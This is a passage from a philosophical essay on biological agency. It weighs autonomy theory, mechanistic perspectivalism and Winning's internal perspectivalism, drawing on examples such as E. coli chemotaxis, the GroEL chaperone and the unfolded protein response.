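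Montévil and Mossio also accept that something is a constraint only in relation to a process and a timescale. This is harmless because, once those are fixed, whether it is a constraint is an objective matter, just as an object's weight is once the planet is fixed. The candle is a bigger problem because two people can use the same timescale and still disagree about what to count as a part.

Campbell Rider defends the theory against the charge that it applies to too many things, arguing that critics misunderstand its abstractions. On Rider's reading, closure is a model that prioritizes generality. That may be a good reason to use it, but a model general enough to fit a candle flame can't distinguish agents from everything else.

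The distinction between a cell and a flame must therefore rest mainly on regulation. Leonardo Bich emphasises that living systems adjust their activities to internal and external conditions in ways that keep them alive. When glucose runs out, *E. coli* can switch to lactose, but a candle that is running low burns in the same way until it goes out. Regulation can also be tested physically, by removing a part. If biologists remove CheY, the messenger protein that makes *E. coli* tumble, the cell lives but can't regulate its swimming. It is hard to think of a part of a flame whose removal would leave it burning but unregulated.

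Still, Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides whether to treat something as a change in the conditions, *p*, or as part of the ordinary exchange between system and environment. For example, a larger flame draws in more air, which a modeller could write as a change in *p*. Ideally, they say, we could apply their definition almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables and find the system, its norms and whether it is acting. They don't claim to have achieved this. Until someone does, two biologists could agree on the definition and the facts but reach different verdicts because they wrote their equations differently. This wouldn't prove that both were right, but we couldn't yet use the theory to work out which one was wrong.

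The theory's best example also raises a problem for it. Barandiaran and colleagues want the agent as a whole to do the regulating, rather than a subsystem that follows a fixed rule whatever state the rest is in, so their example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. But the pathway that leads *E. coli* to aspartate responds the same way to useless chemicals, so it looks more like a reflex, and they leave the status of reflexes open. Biologists could find out how much a given species' metabolism influences its swimming, which supports the theory's claim to objectivity even if some bacteria turn out not to be agents when they swim.

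### Symbionts and viruses

Aphids live on plant sap, which lacks some of the amino acids they need. Bacteria called *Buchnera*, which live inside the aphid's cells, make these amino acids and can't survive anywhere else. If the self-maintaining loop determines the system's boundary, the aphid and its bacteria seem to be one system, and neither is complete alone.

Montévil and Mossio accept that when organisms depend on each other this directly, the closed system is the larger one they form together. To identify the individual organisms within it, they propose counting the dependencies between constraints within a given volume of space. Suppose each of two symbiotic cells has forty dependencies among its own parts, and two more link the cells. As an imaginary box grows to take in the first cell, the count rises to forty. It then stays flat across the gap, which marks where the first organism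 ends, and rises by another forty as the box takes in the second cell. The two links between the cells are counted only once the box is large enough to include them.

This makes individuality a matter of degree, which seems right for *Buchnera*. But the method requires some prior idea of where the cells are, to decide where the box starts. Montévil and Mossio also say we should attribute closure only to the largest loop in the current description, since no one has a complete description of any organism. A new discovery could therefore change where biologists draw the boundary without changing the size of the loop itself.

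Viruses are an easier case for the theory. Outside a cell, a virus doesn't build or repair anything. Inside one, it uses the host's ribosomes, which don't depend on the virus. A virus's genes specify its protein shell, and the shell protects the genes. This isn't enough for self-maintenance, because the shell doesn't make or repair the genes, and infection produces new viruses without maintaining the old one. So the phages that Ball describes as pursuing their prey are not agents on this theory.

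### Fulda's two requirements

Autonomy theory does best on Fulda's first requirement, that a theory locate agency in the causal order. Fulda agrees that closure gives goals a physical basis without adding anything supernatural.

His second requirement is that agency be necessary for explanation, and he thinks the theory fails it. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would turn whichever way the gazelle jumped. The goal of catching the gazelle explains why the cheetah would make one move rather than another in each case. Autonomy theorists identify this goal with an effect that helps keep the cheetah alive. But that a meal would keep it alive is a fact about causes, and we can't tell from it what the cheetah would have done if the gazelle had turned.

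Some autonomy theorists would reject this account of their view. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that autonomous systems support a form of causation special to agents, with norms in place of laws and goals in place of equilibria. To answer Fulda, he would need to show that it explains something that ordinary causes don't. An ordinary causal account of how the cheetah's eyes and muscles work together might also predict which way it turns.

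Fulda also objects that many goals have little to do with survival. An animal that fails to catch an insect usually lives on. If the norm is just to keep existing, anything alive has met it, and it is hard to see how a living thing could do something badly. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that their norms come in degrees and that a threat to the system may be indirect. Other autonomy theorists distinguish two levels of norm, so that a part can do its basic job and still malfunction by failing to respond properly to the body's regulation. In his work on malfunction, Barandiaran calls this distinction more complicated than necessary.

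These replies work for the missed insect but help less with DiFrisco and Gawne's example of the male antechinus, which dies soon after mating. A male looking for a mate seems at least as much an agent as one looking for food, but mating does nothing to maintain him. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that habits and patterns of brain activity could form self-maintaining networks with their own norms. That might explain how a person on hunger strike can be acting as an agent, but it is far-fetched to say that the antechinus dies to preserve a habit.

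Fulda proposes defining agency by what a system does, such as reaching its goals by different routes as circumstances change, and using closure to explain how cells do this. Physicists treat viscosity in a similar way. They define it by how a liquid flows, so honey and milk can both have it despite their different molecules. The molecules explain why each liquid is viscous, but they aren't part of the definition.

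This solves the problem of the antechinus, since he pursues mates flexibly whether or not it is good for him. It also gives a better reason to exclude the flame, which has no alternative way of getting wax. Viscosity doesn't depend on an observer, and agency needn't either just because it is defined by behaviour. The drawback is that self-maintenance is no longer the mark of an agent, and Fulda accepts that there will be borderline cases.

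### Kant's "as if"

Autonomy theorists often trace their view to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1790 that an organism is "cause and effect of itself". But Kant didn't think that we discover purposes in organisms. The philosopher Lenny Moss illustrates this with objects on a desk. If one falls off, we apply a law we already have, the law of gravity. But when an object takes off and heads for the window, we have no law to apply, so we judge that it is acting for a purpose of its own. Kant called the first kind of judgement determining and the second reflecting.

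Kant thought that we can make only the second kind of judgement about what makes an organism a purposeful whole. We treat its parts as if they existed for the sake of the whole, because human minds can't understand it in any other way. Biologists should look for mechanisms wherever they can, but they have to take the organism's original organisation as given.

On this view, purpose depends on a standpoint, but humans cannot choose a different one. Even if everyone agreed that a cell has purposes, those purposes would still be partly due to how we think. By contrast, Okasha's "as-if" thinking is an optional tool for biologists who already have another explanation, natural selection.

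Moss objects that Virenque and Mossio adopt Kant's description of organisms but drop his warning, treating closure as an ordinary scientific fact. They say that a cell's purpose is to preserve its own organisation, but also that a cell adapts by changing its organisation. According to Moss, these claims contradict each other, and Virenque and Mossio cover this up by pointing out that "autonomy" means giving oneself norms.

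Montévil and Mossio have a better answer. The closed loop lasts even though its members can change. When a cell starts making enzymes to break down lactose, its organisation changes, but its parts still maintain one another. The change needn't be mysterious, because we know a good deal about the genetic switch that produces it.

Moss also objects that the theory reduces agency to looking after oneself. Some bacteria respond to changes in their environment by forming clusters, and Moss thinks this cooperation is surely agency too. An autonomy theorist could reply that each cell joins for its own benefit, but would have to show this case by case. Moss would rather keep "autonomy" as a placeholder, in Kant's spirit, until someone finds a scientific principle to replace it.

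Kant's case for the "as if" rests partly on a judgement about what science could never explain. He agreed with the naturalist Johann Blumenbach that it was contrary to reason to suppose lifeless matter had formed itself into living things. Few biologists would now accept this. The loop of ribosomes, enzymes and membrane consists of ordinary causal steps, so we can understand how the parts of a cell maintain the whole without judging that they do so for its sake. But we can't tell from the loop whether the cell's survival is its goal or only the result of how its parts work, and biologists who disagreed about this would make the same predictions about the cell.

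## A protein-folding molecule: how a mechanism's boundaries depend on what is explained

Autonomy theorists look for agency in the way a cell's parts work together, and they assume that this organisation exists whether or not a biologist is studying it. Many philosophers of mechanism agree that the causes are there, but think that which of them belong to a mechanism depends partly on what someone wants to explain. If they are right, we can't simply ask whether agency is a mechanism or a matter of perspective, because mechanisms are themselves partly a matter of perspective.

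### One barrel, several mechanisms

A newly made protein is a long chain that has to fold into a particular shape before it can function. Molecules called chaperones help it fold. GroEL, a well-known chaperone in *E. coli*, is a hollow barrel. An unfolded protein sticks to the rim, and a smaller protein then closes the opening, trapping the unfolded protein inside. There it has about ten seconds to fold without getting tangled with other proteins. The barrel then opens, releases the protein and returns to its original shape. ATP, the cell's main fuel, powers the cycle.

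Winning, in *Mechanistic Causation and Constraints*, points out that we can describe a chaperone as a collection of atoms and bonds or as a single object with a certain shape. A chemist who wants to know why a mutant chaperone falls apart needs the atoms, while someone asking which proteins will fit inside it needs the shape. Winning thinks neither description is the right one, and Teller takes a similar view of the two models of water.

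What counts as part of the mechanism also varies, depending on the phenomenon we choose.

| What we want to explain | What belongs to the mechanism |
|---|---|
| How one of the cell's proteins gets its shape | The barrel, its lid, ATP and the protein itself |
| How an overheated cell stops its proteins from clumping | All of these, plus other chaperones, enzymes that destroy damaged proteins, and the system that switches on the genes for them |
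| How the virus T4 makes its shell inside the cell | The barrel, ATP, the viral shell protein, and a different lid that the virus's own genes encode |

The barrel does much the same thing in all three cases, but the cell's own lid is part of the mechanism for folding the cell's proteins and not the one for making the virus's shell.

Carl Craver, a leading philosopher of mechanism, writes that "the world does not come prechunked into mechanisms". He and William Bechtel say that there are "only mechanisms for phenomena", so it makes no sense to ask what is in a mechanism until someone has said what it is a mechanism for. Philosophers sometimes call this Glennan's Law, after Stuart Glennan, who made the same point in 1996. Because scientists choose which phenomenon to explain, Craver describes his view as a kind of perspectivalism.

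### What experiments can settle

Most of these philosophers still think that mechanisms are real. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once we have decided what interests us, "the facts pick up from there". A biologist can choose to study how a cell folds its proteins, but the facts determine which parts of the cell do the folding, and the filaments it swims with are not among them.

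People can also be mistaken about the phenomenon they choose to explain. The ancient physician Galen thought that blood passed through the wall in the middle of the heart, so he thought the wall was a kind of filter. In a healthy adult, no blood passes through this wall, so there was no filtering mechanism to find.

Some ways of dividing a mechanism into parts are better than others, too. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, imagined two watchmakers whom customers keep interrupting. One builds watches from small sub-assemblies, so he loses only a little work each time, while the other has to start the whole watch again. Simon expected evolution to favour the same kind of organisation, in which the pieces of each part interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside it. The barrel's fourteen protein subunits fit this description. We could treat the left half of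 the barrel as a part instead, but that wouldn't help us understand how the barrel works.

Philosophers disagree about how far nature constrains where scientists draw a mechanism's boundaries. Bechtel emphasises the limits of what scientists can understand, while Glennan emphasises how much experiments restrict their choices.

Craver proposed a test in 2007 for whether something is part of a mechanism, which he called mutual manipulability. The roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when someone touches its head. To show that a touch-sensitive neuron inside the worm is part of the mechanism, researchers need two results:

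- Changing the neuron changes how the worm backs up. For example, the worm reacts less if they destroy the neuron.
- Changing whether the worm backs up changes the neuron. When they touch the worm to make it back up, the neuron fires.

Either result alone could mislead us. A worm won't back up without oxygen, but making it back up doesn't add oxygen to the room. A heart makes more noise when it pumps harder, but muffling the noise doesn't affect the pumping.

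Passing the test is meant to be enough to show that something is a part, but a real part can fail it. If two touch neurons can substitute for each other, destroying just one may make no difference.

The deeper problem, critics pointed out, is that the neuron's firing is part of the worm's backing up, and a whole can't cause one of its own parts. A clean test of cause and effect would also require changing the whole while leaving all its parts alone, which is impossible.

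Craver, Glennan and Povich repair the test in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* by replacing the whole process with its beginning and end. Touching the worm makes the neuron fire, and the firing helps make the worm move backwards. Both steps are ordinary cases of one event causing another. The firing that the touch produces in one experiment must also be the kind that affects the movement in the other. Anything that lies causally between the touch and the movement then counts as part of the mechanism.

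Baumgartner and Casini argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the new version doesn't remove the confusion. Their objection matters to anyone who wants a general definition of a part, but it is no reason to doubt that the touch neurons are parts.

Interests still matter in the repaired test because someone has to choose the beginning and the end. If you keep tapping a worm's dish, the worm gradually stops reacting. A biologist who wants to explain this has chosen a different end point from one who wants to explain how the worm responds to a single touch. Her mechanism therefore includes gradual changes in the connections between neurons, which may be irrelevant to the single response. But her choice doesn't determine which changes actually lead from the taps to the worm no longer reacting.

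### Levels that cross

Realists often add that mechanisms come in levels. The worm's backing up involves neurons firing, and a neuron's firing involves tiny channels opening. Things on the same level affect each other, and together they make up the things on the level above. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that philosophers who think our interests determine what a mechanism is for must accept that our interests determine its levels too.

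The argument uses two ways neurons affect each other. At a synapse, one neuron releases chemicals that affect the next, so the two neurons are on the same level. But neurons firing together also produce an electric field, which can change the timing of another neuron's firing. In one experiment, slow waves of activity continued to spread through brain tissue after researchers cut the tissue to rule out signals through synapses. The field is on a higher level than the neurons that produce it, but on the same level as the neuron it affects. Two neurons can therefore be on the same level in the synaptic mechanism and on different levels in the electrical one. A neuron that contributes to the field and responds to it is on two levels at once.

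This is a strong argument against the idea that a brain has a single set of levels. It doesn't show that the levels are up to us once we have specified the mechanism. A woman can be junior to a colleague at work and in charge of him in the choir she conducts. Her rank depends on the organisation, but anyone who knows both organisations can work out her rank in each. The argument also doesn't cast doubt on the neurons or their effects on each other, since it relies on the fact that both synapses and fields affect neurons.

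### A rod between two particles

Winning tries to identify what all these descriptions have in common. He argues that objects, mechanisms and their powers depend on a perspective, but that constraints don't. He defines a constraint as any limit on how a system can change, which is broader than Montévil and Mossio's definition. A closed box, for example, stops particles from getting in or out.

Limits can help explain what a mechanism does, because they can make new things possible. Winning borrows an example from the philosopher Cliff Hooker, who points out that a skeleton stops us from bending our arms as an octopus does, but gives our muscles something to pull against. The barrel similarly helps a protein fold by shutting it in.

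Winning's simplest example is a pair of particles with a rigid bond between them, which we can picture as a rod of length *L*. It takes three coordinates to give the position of each particle, so six for both. The rod adds one equation:

(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² + (*z*₁ − *z*₂)² = *L*²

Six coordinates minus one equation leaves five degrees of freedom, or independent ways for the pair to move. Once we know five of the coordinates, the sixth has at most two possible values. Suppose, for example, that the rod is 5 centimetres long, the first particle is at (0, 0, 0), and the second has *x* = 3 and *y* = 0. Then *z*² = 25 − 9 = 16, so *z* must be 4 or −4.

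We can also describe the pair as a single rod. Three coordinates give its centre and two angles give its direction, so there are again five degrees of freedom. (We don't need a third angle, because turning the rod about its own length moves neither particle.) We no longer need the equation, but Winning says that the constraint is still there, because we have built it into the new coordinates. Other constraints, such as the box and many of those in proteins, stay in the equations whatever coordinates we use.

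Measurements of gases support his view that the constraint is more than a way of writing things down. Each independent way in which a gas molecule can travel or rotate takes up about 4.2 joules per mole for every degree of warming. Argon consists of single atoms, which can travel in three directions. Warming a mole of it by one degree at constant volume takes about 12.5 joules, or 3 × 4.2. Nitrogen consists of pairs of atoms, which can also rotate in two ways, and at room temperature it takes about 20.8 joules, or 5 × 4.2. At several thousand degrees it takes more, because the bonds also vibrate. The bond's rigidity therefore depends on the temperature, not on whether we think of a nitrogen molecule as one thing or two.

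### Two languages at once

A remark by Howard Pattee, a physicist and theoretical biologist whose ideas Winning draws on heavily, seems to threaten this conclusion. Pattee said that a physicist who adds an equation of constraint "is really writing in two languages at the same time". Described as particles, the two particles could move apart, since otherwise the rod would have nothing to prevent, but described as a rod, they can't. Someone who only described the pair as a rod would have no reason to say that anything was limiting it. So a constraint seems to require two perspectives rather than being independent of perspective.

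Winning accepts that the *concept* of a constraint involves more than one way of describing a system, but he replies that the constraint itself doesn't depend on how we divide the world into objects. If we talk only about atoms, we lose sight of the chaperone's power to fold proteins, because that power belongs to the chaperone as an object. But the same limits on how the atoms can move remain. He admits that talking about undivided "stuff" with limits on it is a kind of perspective, but one that doesn't draw any boundaries.

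The reply is mostly convincing, because Pattee's remark is about what we need to *state* a constraint, and a constraint can have effects without anyone stating it. To say that a door is locked, we have to think of it as something that could have opened, but the locked door keeps a dog out whether or not the dog understands locks.

However, the *size* of a constraint does seem to depend on the description we start with. We subtracted one from six because we began with two points. If we had begun with all the electrons and nuclei in the pair, we would have had more coordinates and needed more equations. But the pair will move the same way when pushed, whichever description we start with.

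Winning also makes the more controversial claim that constraints are basic and belong to systems themselves. He contrasts this with a picture he traces to Descartes, in which matter is inert and laws outside it make it move. Bonds form and break all the time, so he thinks external laws would have to keep changing to account for them. A defender of laws could answer that the laws stay the same and produce a stiff bond wherever atoms are in the right arrangement. We don't need to settle this to decide about agency, because on both views the bond is stiff whether or not anyone observes it.

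A bigger difficulty for agency is that we can't identify which thing is acting from constraints alone. Winning says that the chaperone is active because its internal structure lets it constrain something outside it, while the protein is passive because its structure lets something outside constrain it. But "outside" assumes a boundary. If we treat the chaperone and the protein as one system, the system changes shape, but nothing in it acts on anything external. Autonomy theorists would reply that a cell, unlike a chaperone, makes its own boundary. They would then need closure or regulation to determine the boundary, since constraints in general can't.

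### What "agency is a mechanism" can mean

Someone who says that agency is a mechanism has to say which phenomenon the mechanism is for. In *E. coli*, the mechanism for swimming towards food includes the receptors, the proteins CheA and CheY, and the motors. The mechanism for staying alive includes the membrane, the ribosomes and much else, but a cell in a rich broth can live without CheY. Biologists can test both claims by removing parts of the cell. They can also show that some things, such as geysers, contain neither mechanism.

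We can't learn from these experiments whether "agency" should mean swimming towards food or staying alive. Harvey could discover how blood circulates because his opponents knew what it would mean for blood to move from one place to another. But people who disagree about agency often disagree about what a mechanism for it would have to produce. Some require flexible pursuit of a goal, and others require action for a reason. Knowing every cause at work in a bacterium wouldn't settle that disagreement.

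We also can't learn from experiments on parts whether a mechanism is doing what it *ought* to do. When the barrel folds the virus T4's shell protein, it helps the virus and harms the cell. We can know every step of the process without knowing whether to call this success or failure. Craver thinks such judgements depend on what we take the mechanism to be for. This matters for agency because an agent is supposed to be able to fail by its own standards, not only by ours.

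Mechanisms are relative to phenomena, but this gives little support to the claim that agency depends on an observer. If two biologists choose the same phenomenon and reach opposite conclusions about whether CheY is part of its mechanism, at least one of them is wrong. Winning makes the stronger claim that mechanisms are real *as mechanisms* only because someone, usually a biologist, has identified them. This doesn't follow from Glennan's Law. Any two villages in Wales are some distance apart, whether or not anyone has thought of measuring it. Likewise, a phenomenon can have a mechanism that no one has thought of looking for, and chaperones were folding proteins long before there were biologists. Because Winning holds the stronger view, he has to say whose perspective makes an agent a mechanism, and he answers that it can be the agent's own.

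## A cell that checks its own parts: agents that supply their own perspective

If something counts as a mechanism only because someone has picked it out, and agents are mechanisms, then every agent seems to need someone to pick it out. Winning thinks an agent can do this for itself. His main evidence comes from cells, which contain molecules that detect when other parts of the cell go wrong.

### Observers without end

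The argument assumes that agents are real and that "agent" is not a natural kind with one correct boundary. Winning defends the first assumption by arguing that positing is something somebody does, as when astronomers posited a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit. There have to be agents before there can be posits, so he concludes that agents can't be mere posits themselves.

This shows only that whoever does the positing is real. The astronomers who posited the planet Vulcan existed, even though the planet didn't. Biologists could likewise be real agents even if they had only posited the agency of bacteria.

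The two assumptions are also hard to combine. Suppose that Ann is an agent only from Ben's perspective. If only agents have perspectives, Ben must be an agent too, so his status depends on Cath's perspective, and so on. If the chain never ends, it is hard to see how anyone in it is an agent, just as saying that each person borrowed a book from someone else doesn't explain where the book came from. But if the chain ends with someone who is an agent regardless of perspective, agency doesn't always depend on a perspective.

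Winning blames an assumption he calls external perspectivalism, which says that if a thing's status depends on a perspective, the perspective must belong to something else. He replaces it with internal perspectivalism, which allows the perspective to be the thing's own. This helps only if something can have a perspective before it has a mind or counts as an agent. He therefore needs a very minimal notion of a perspective, and he develops one by asking what makes it true that part of an organism is working properly.

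### The mouse and the silent hawk

Winning (2020) argues in *Internal perspectivalism* that most theories of proper working face what philosophers of knowledge call the generality problem. Some of those philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Suppose you look out of the window on a foggy night and come to believe that a friend is standing under the street lamp. The process that produced your belief can be described as looking at something at night, looking at something well lit, or looking through fog. These processes aren't equally reliable, and the theory doesn't specify which one to assess.

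His biological example is a population of mice hunted by hawks that make noise in a certain frequency band. Over many generations, the mice evolve hearing that is especially sensitive to that band, and they gain almost nothing from hearing anything else. Then a mutation makes some hawks nearly silent in that band, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. On a popular theory, a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing, so whether the mouse's hearing is malfunctioning depends on how we describe what it was selected to do.

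| What selection favoured the hearing for | Is it malfunctioning? |
|---|---|
| Detecting sounds in general | No |
| Detecting predators that are noisy in that band | No |
| Detecting hawks | Yes |
| Detecting predators | Yes |

All four descriptions fit the history. Mice that heard the hawks left more offspring, but nothing in that process classified the events as "hawk" rather than "noise". Winning concludes that natural selection can't supply the standard because it has no fixed scheme for classifying things.

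A defender of natural selection could reply that the mouse's ear works exactly as its ancestors' ears did and that only the hawk has changed. A trait could then count as malfunctioning only if it would also have failed in the conditions in which it evolved. By this standard, the mouse's ear isn't malfunctioning, which is a sensible result. However, someone still has to say which features of the old conditions matter, so the standard only partly solves the problem.

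Winning thinks relying on scientists' interests doesn't work either. If an effect is a function merely because researchers find it interesting, calling it a function explains nothing about the organism. If researchers have an objective reason for their interest, that reason is the real theory, and they have to state it in a way that avoids the generality problem. He makes a related complaint about autonomy theory, which is that an organism can maintain itself in different ways at different times, and we can describe each way in more or less detail.

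### Sorting without a mind

People can settle on a level of generality by ignoring details. To tell houses from other buildings, you have to notice some features and disregard others, such as the number of windows. Following Howard Pattee and the philosopher Fred Dretske, Winning holds that this selective loss of detail doesn't require a mind. An enzyme that breaks down a sugar will work on any molecule of that sugar, even though the molecules differ slightly in shape when they reach it. This fixed way of treating different things as the same is all Winning means by a perspective.

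Sorting alone doesn't create a standard that anything could fail to meet. A sieve separates large pebbles from small ones, but that doesn't make the large ones defective. To explain what else is needed, Winning draws on the philosopher John Haugeland, who argued that norms can arise among creatures that suppress deviations in one another's behaviour. Chess players who had never written down the rules could still have a rule that the king moves one square at a time, as long as they all recognised the same piece as the king and objected when someone moved it too far.

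The checking can also be a separate job. Winning imagines an automated factory in which some robots build things and others inspect the builders. The inspectors leave a working robot alone and send a faulty one for repair or scrap. None of them needs to understand what it is doing. In his view, the inspectors' pattern of responses sets the standard for the factory, and would do so even if the factory had come together by chance last week. His theory therefore differs from one based on evolutionary history.

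### How a cell checks its proteins

Real cells contain something like these inspectors. Animal, plant and yeast cells make many of their proteins in a network of membranes called the endoplasmic reticulum. When proteins there don't fold correctly, the cell begins a series of events called the unfolded protein response.

1. Something such as heat or acidity stops proteins from folding or makes folded ones come undone.
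2. When unfolded proteins build up, they activate sensor proteins in the membrane called Ire1, ATF6 and PERK.
3. The sensors trigger changes that give the cell a chance to catch up. It makes more chaperones, enlarges the network and produces new proteins more slowly. It may also stop preparing to divide.
4. If the build-up is bad enough, the sensors can trigger the cell's death. Enzymes called caspases take it apart in an orderly way that limits damage to the surrounding tissue.

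Winning compares the sensors to the inspectors. The proteins are folding badly by the *cell's* standard, because the cell contains something that distinguishes this condition from the normal one and responds to it. Bacteria also have checks. Kelly Hughes and colleagues found that when a bacterium loses the filament it swims with, it can grow a new one on the same base. They concluded that it must have a separate repair mechanism, but hadn't identified it.

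This suggests a way to decide whether a chaperone is succeeding or failing when it folds a virus's shell protein. We can check whether anything in the cell responds to this as a fault in the chaperone. If nothing does, the chaperone is working properly by the cell's standard, even though the virus will go on to kill the cell.

This account also differs from autonomy theory in how it treats the cell's death in the last step. If a cell's only standard is to keep itself going, as in autonomy theory, then a cell that takes itself apart has failed completely. Winning's account allows that such a cell may still be enforcing its standard as it dies.

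### Who decides what the sensor detects?

Biologists describe these sensors as detecting unfolded proteins, but they could have described them differently. On one well-supported model, a chaperone called BiP normally binds to the sensors and keeps them inactive until unfolded proteins draw it away, so we could also say that the sensors detect a shortage of free BiP. Some disturbances to the fats in the membrane activate them too. If a biologist has to choose between these descriptions, the cell's perspective seems to depend on the biologist's.

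Winning answers a similar objection about a frog that flicks its tongue at flies. Philosophers have argued about whether the frog detects flies, food, or small dark moving things. Winning replies that the frog has only one category and that the difficulty is in translating it into our language, which has several. This is a good reply, because experiments can show which conditions activate Ire1, and the answer will be the same whatever we call those conditions.

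It is harder to say why the response counts as a correction. Cells have enzymes that destroy misfolded proteins, and your gut has enzymes that destroy the proteins in an egg. Both break down some molecules and not others, but we don't think the egg proteins have malfunctioned. Winning would say that the cell is responding to how one of its own parts has performed. He could point to a causal difference to avoid relying on an observer to decide what counts as a performance. The unfolded protein response changes how the cell folds the proteins it makes next, whereas digesting an egg doesn't change how hens make eggs.

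Some enforced standards are also bad ones. In type 1 diabetes, immune cells recognise the cells that make insulin and destroy them. If whatever gets suppressed counts as malfunctioning, then the insulin-making cells are malfunctioning, even though they were doing what the body needed. Winning accepts that an outsider might think the enforced standards are bad. He could add that the immune cells are the ones malfunctioning, because the body normally restrains or removes such cells. But in this case those safeguards didn't work, and to call that a malfunction he would need something that checks the safeguards. The chain of checks has to stop somewhere, and the last check can't malfunction by this test because nothing checks it.

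Whole organs raise another difficulty, because nothing in the body inspects the heart and intervenes when it fails. Winning suggests that the standard for the heart is the sum of all the checks on its molecules and cells. If one device checks for a 1 and the next checks for a 5, the pair enforces the sequence "1, 5", which neither enforces alone. He admits that no one knows enough to trace this in a real heart. Some babies are born with a hole in the wall between the heart's lower chambers. Many small holes close by themselves, but large ones usually don't. Every cell in a heart with a large hole could pass its own checks while the heart pumped badly. On Winning's account, the heart would then be working properly, unless the body also checks the heart's overall shape.

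A similar answer applies to the mouse's hearing. Winning says the checks inside the mouse together set a definite standard, which may not match any of the descriptions in the table. So the account implies there is a fact about whether the ear is malfunctioning, but to learn it we would have to know how the mouse's body monitors its hearing.

### From inspectors to controllers

Winning treats the inspectors as an example of what he calls an observer-worker system. Such a system sorts situations into types and has a set of possible responses, with a fixed link between types and responses. An inspector distinguishes two types of situation (working and faulty) and has two responses (leave alone and intervene).

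The word "worker" comes from physics, where work is an organised transfer of energy, such as gas pushing a piston, and heat is a disorganised one. Physicists measure disorder by entropy, which Ludwig Boltzmann defined as

*S* = *k* ln *W*

where *W* is the number of equally likely microscopic arrangements and *k* is a constant. Doubling the number of arrangements always adds the same amount, *k* ln 2, to the entropy. But no value of *S* marks the point at which motion becomes organised enough to count as work. Winning thinks that only a perspective can draw that line, and that an observer-worker system is the simplest thing that has one. For that system, any motion that makes no difference to its sorting is just noise.

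A controller is an observer-worker system whose responses are all settings of the same thing, such as a lamp that can be on or off. Winning borrows the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's distinction between control and influence. Rescher describes a reservoir whose outlet pipe has two valves, with a person at each. Either person can stop the water alone, but it flows only if both open their valves, so each has some control over the flow. Taking vitamins gives you no control over whether you catch a cold, even if it makes a cold less likely.

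A controller is *autonomous* if its own sorting determines which setting goes with which situation. By this definition, a light switch is autonomous because it turns many slightly different lever positions into just "on" or "off". The Watt governor, which steadies a steam engine, is not autonomous. Its arms swing outwards as the shaft speeds up and gradually close a valve. Since this happens continuously, nothing in the governor separates the right speed from the wrong one. Winning says the engineer who set it up is doing the controlling. This result is odd, because many people would think the governor is more like an agent than the light switch.

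The difference between a switch and a dial is also one of degree. Biochemists often describe how strongly a molecule's target responds by the formula

response = *c*ⁿ / (*K*ⁿ + *c*ⁿ)

where *c* is the molecule's concentration, *K* is the concentration that produces half the maximum response, and *n* measures how steep the response is. To raise the response from 10 to 90 per cent of the maximum, the concentration has to increase by a factor of 81^(1/*n*).

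| Steepness (*n*) | Increase needed to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 times |
| 4 | 3 times |
| 10 | About 1.6 times |

The target behaves like a dial at *n* = 1 and close to a switch at *n* = 10, which is roughly the value biophysicists have measured for *E. coli*'s motors. There is no value in between at which sorting begins.

An opponent could say that someone therefore has to choose a level of detail at which to call a thing a switch. Donald MacKay, a theorist of control whom Winning quotes with approval, comes close to this view when he argues that we can say a switch has two possible states only if our description leaves out some of the physical detail. But steepness is itself a measurable fact, and the lamp really is equally bright over a range of lever positions. A better conclusion is that having a perspective comes in degrees. This weakens Winning's claim that the sorting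 happens at one fixed level, but it doesn't make the sorting depend on an observer.

*E. coli*'s swimming ranks low on this scale of sophistication. The messenger protein CheY makes a tumble more likely but doesn't guarantee one, which by Rescher's standard looks more like influence than control. Winning also says that *E. coli*, unlike the paramecium (another single-celled swimmer), can't aim at a target. He regards aiming as the minimum requirement for goal-directed behaviour.

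### What it takes to choose

For Winning, an agent is a control system that makes choices. A machine that lets only small balls through a grid selects them but doesn't choose them. Winning follows the philosopher T. F. Daveney, who argued that we always choose a state of affairs, and that we choose it because we think it is the best one available. A carpenter who takes the tool that will do the job best has made a choice, but someone who takes a card from a magician's face-down pack has only picked one, because they have no reason to prefer it.

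To prefer one state of affairs to another, a system has to represent the preferred state as something it may or may not control. Suppose you want a drinks can to be on a higher shelf. If you lower your head, the can will look higher, but you know you haven't moved it. You have to track where the can is separately from how it looks and what your muscles are doing. A thermostat doesn't represent whether it controls the room's temperature.

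You can therefore believe that the can is on the shelf or want it to be there. Winning thinks that being able to believe or want the same thing allows an agent to have reasons of its own. He even claims that you couldn't believe the sky was blue if you were unable to prefer that it be blue. You don't need to be able to change the sky's colour, but if someone gave you buttons that changed it, you would have to be capable of preferring one colour to another.

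Experiments on rats show how one might test for preferences. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine describe hungry rats that learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then let the rats eat pellets away from the lever and gave them injections that made them sick. When the rats could press the lever again, they were reluctant to, although no pellets were coming out and they had never been sick after pressing it. They seem to have combined their knowledge that the lever produces pellets with their knowledge that the pellets are now bad.

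In another experiment, rats that had never eaten their fill of carbohydrate or protein learned one action to get each. When the experimenters let them fill up on one food, they worked only for the other. The philosopher Kim Sterelny pointed out that the rats might not be comparing outcomes. They could have a separate drive for each food and act on the stronger one. Like Sterelny, Winning thinks real preference requires comparing outcomes across different drives, so these results don't settle whether rats are agents in his sense.

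He offers this demanding definition as a point of comparison for other definitions, not as the only correct one. Bacteria are not agents under this definition, but they can still contain observer-worker systems that have their own standards. Whether a rat compares outcomes depends on the rat, not on the experimenter's standpoint.

### Is the argument circular?

According to Winning, a system's own perspective makes it an agent. This sounds circular, since an agent must exist before it can have a perspective, but Winning answers that it already exists as a real pattern, in Dennett's sense, whatever anyone calls it. The pattern is a particular organisation of physical constraints, which gives the system a perspective by sorting things and responding to them.

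This does remove the circle. Suppose a woman makes a rule never to drink coffee after noon. The rule exists only because of her, and she breaks it if she has an espresso at three, but she already existed when she made the rule.

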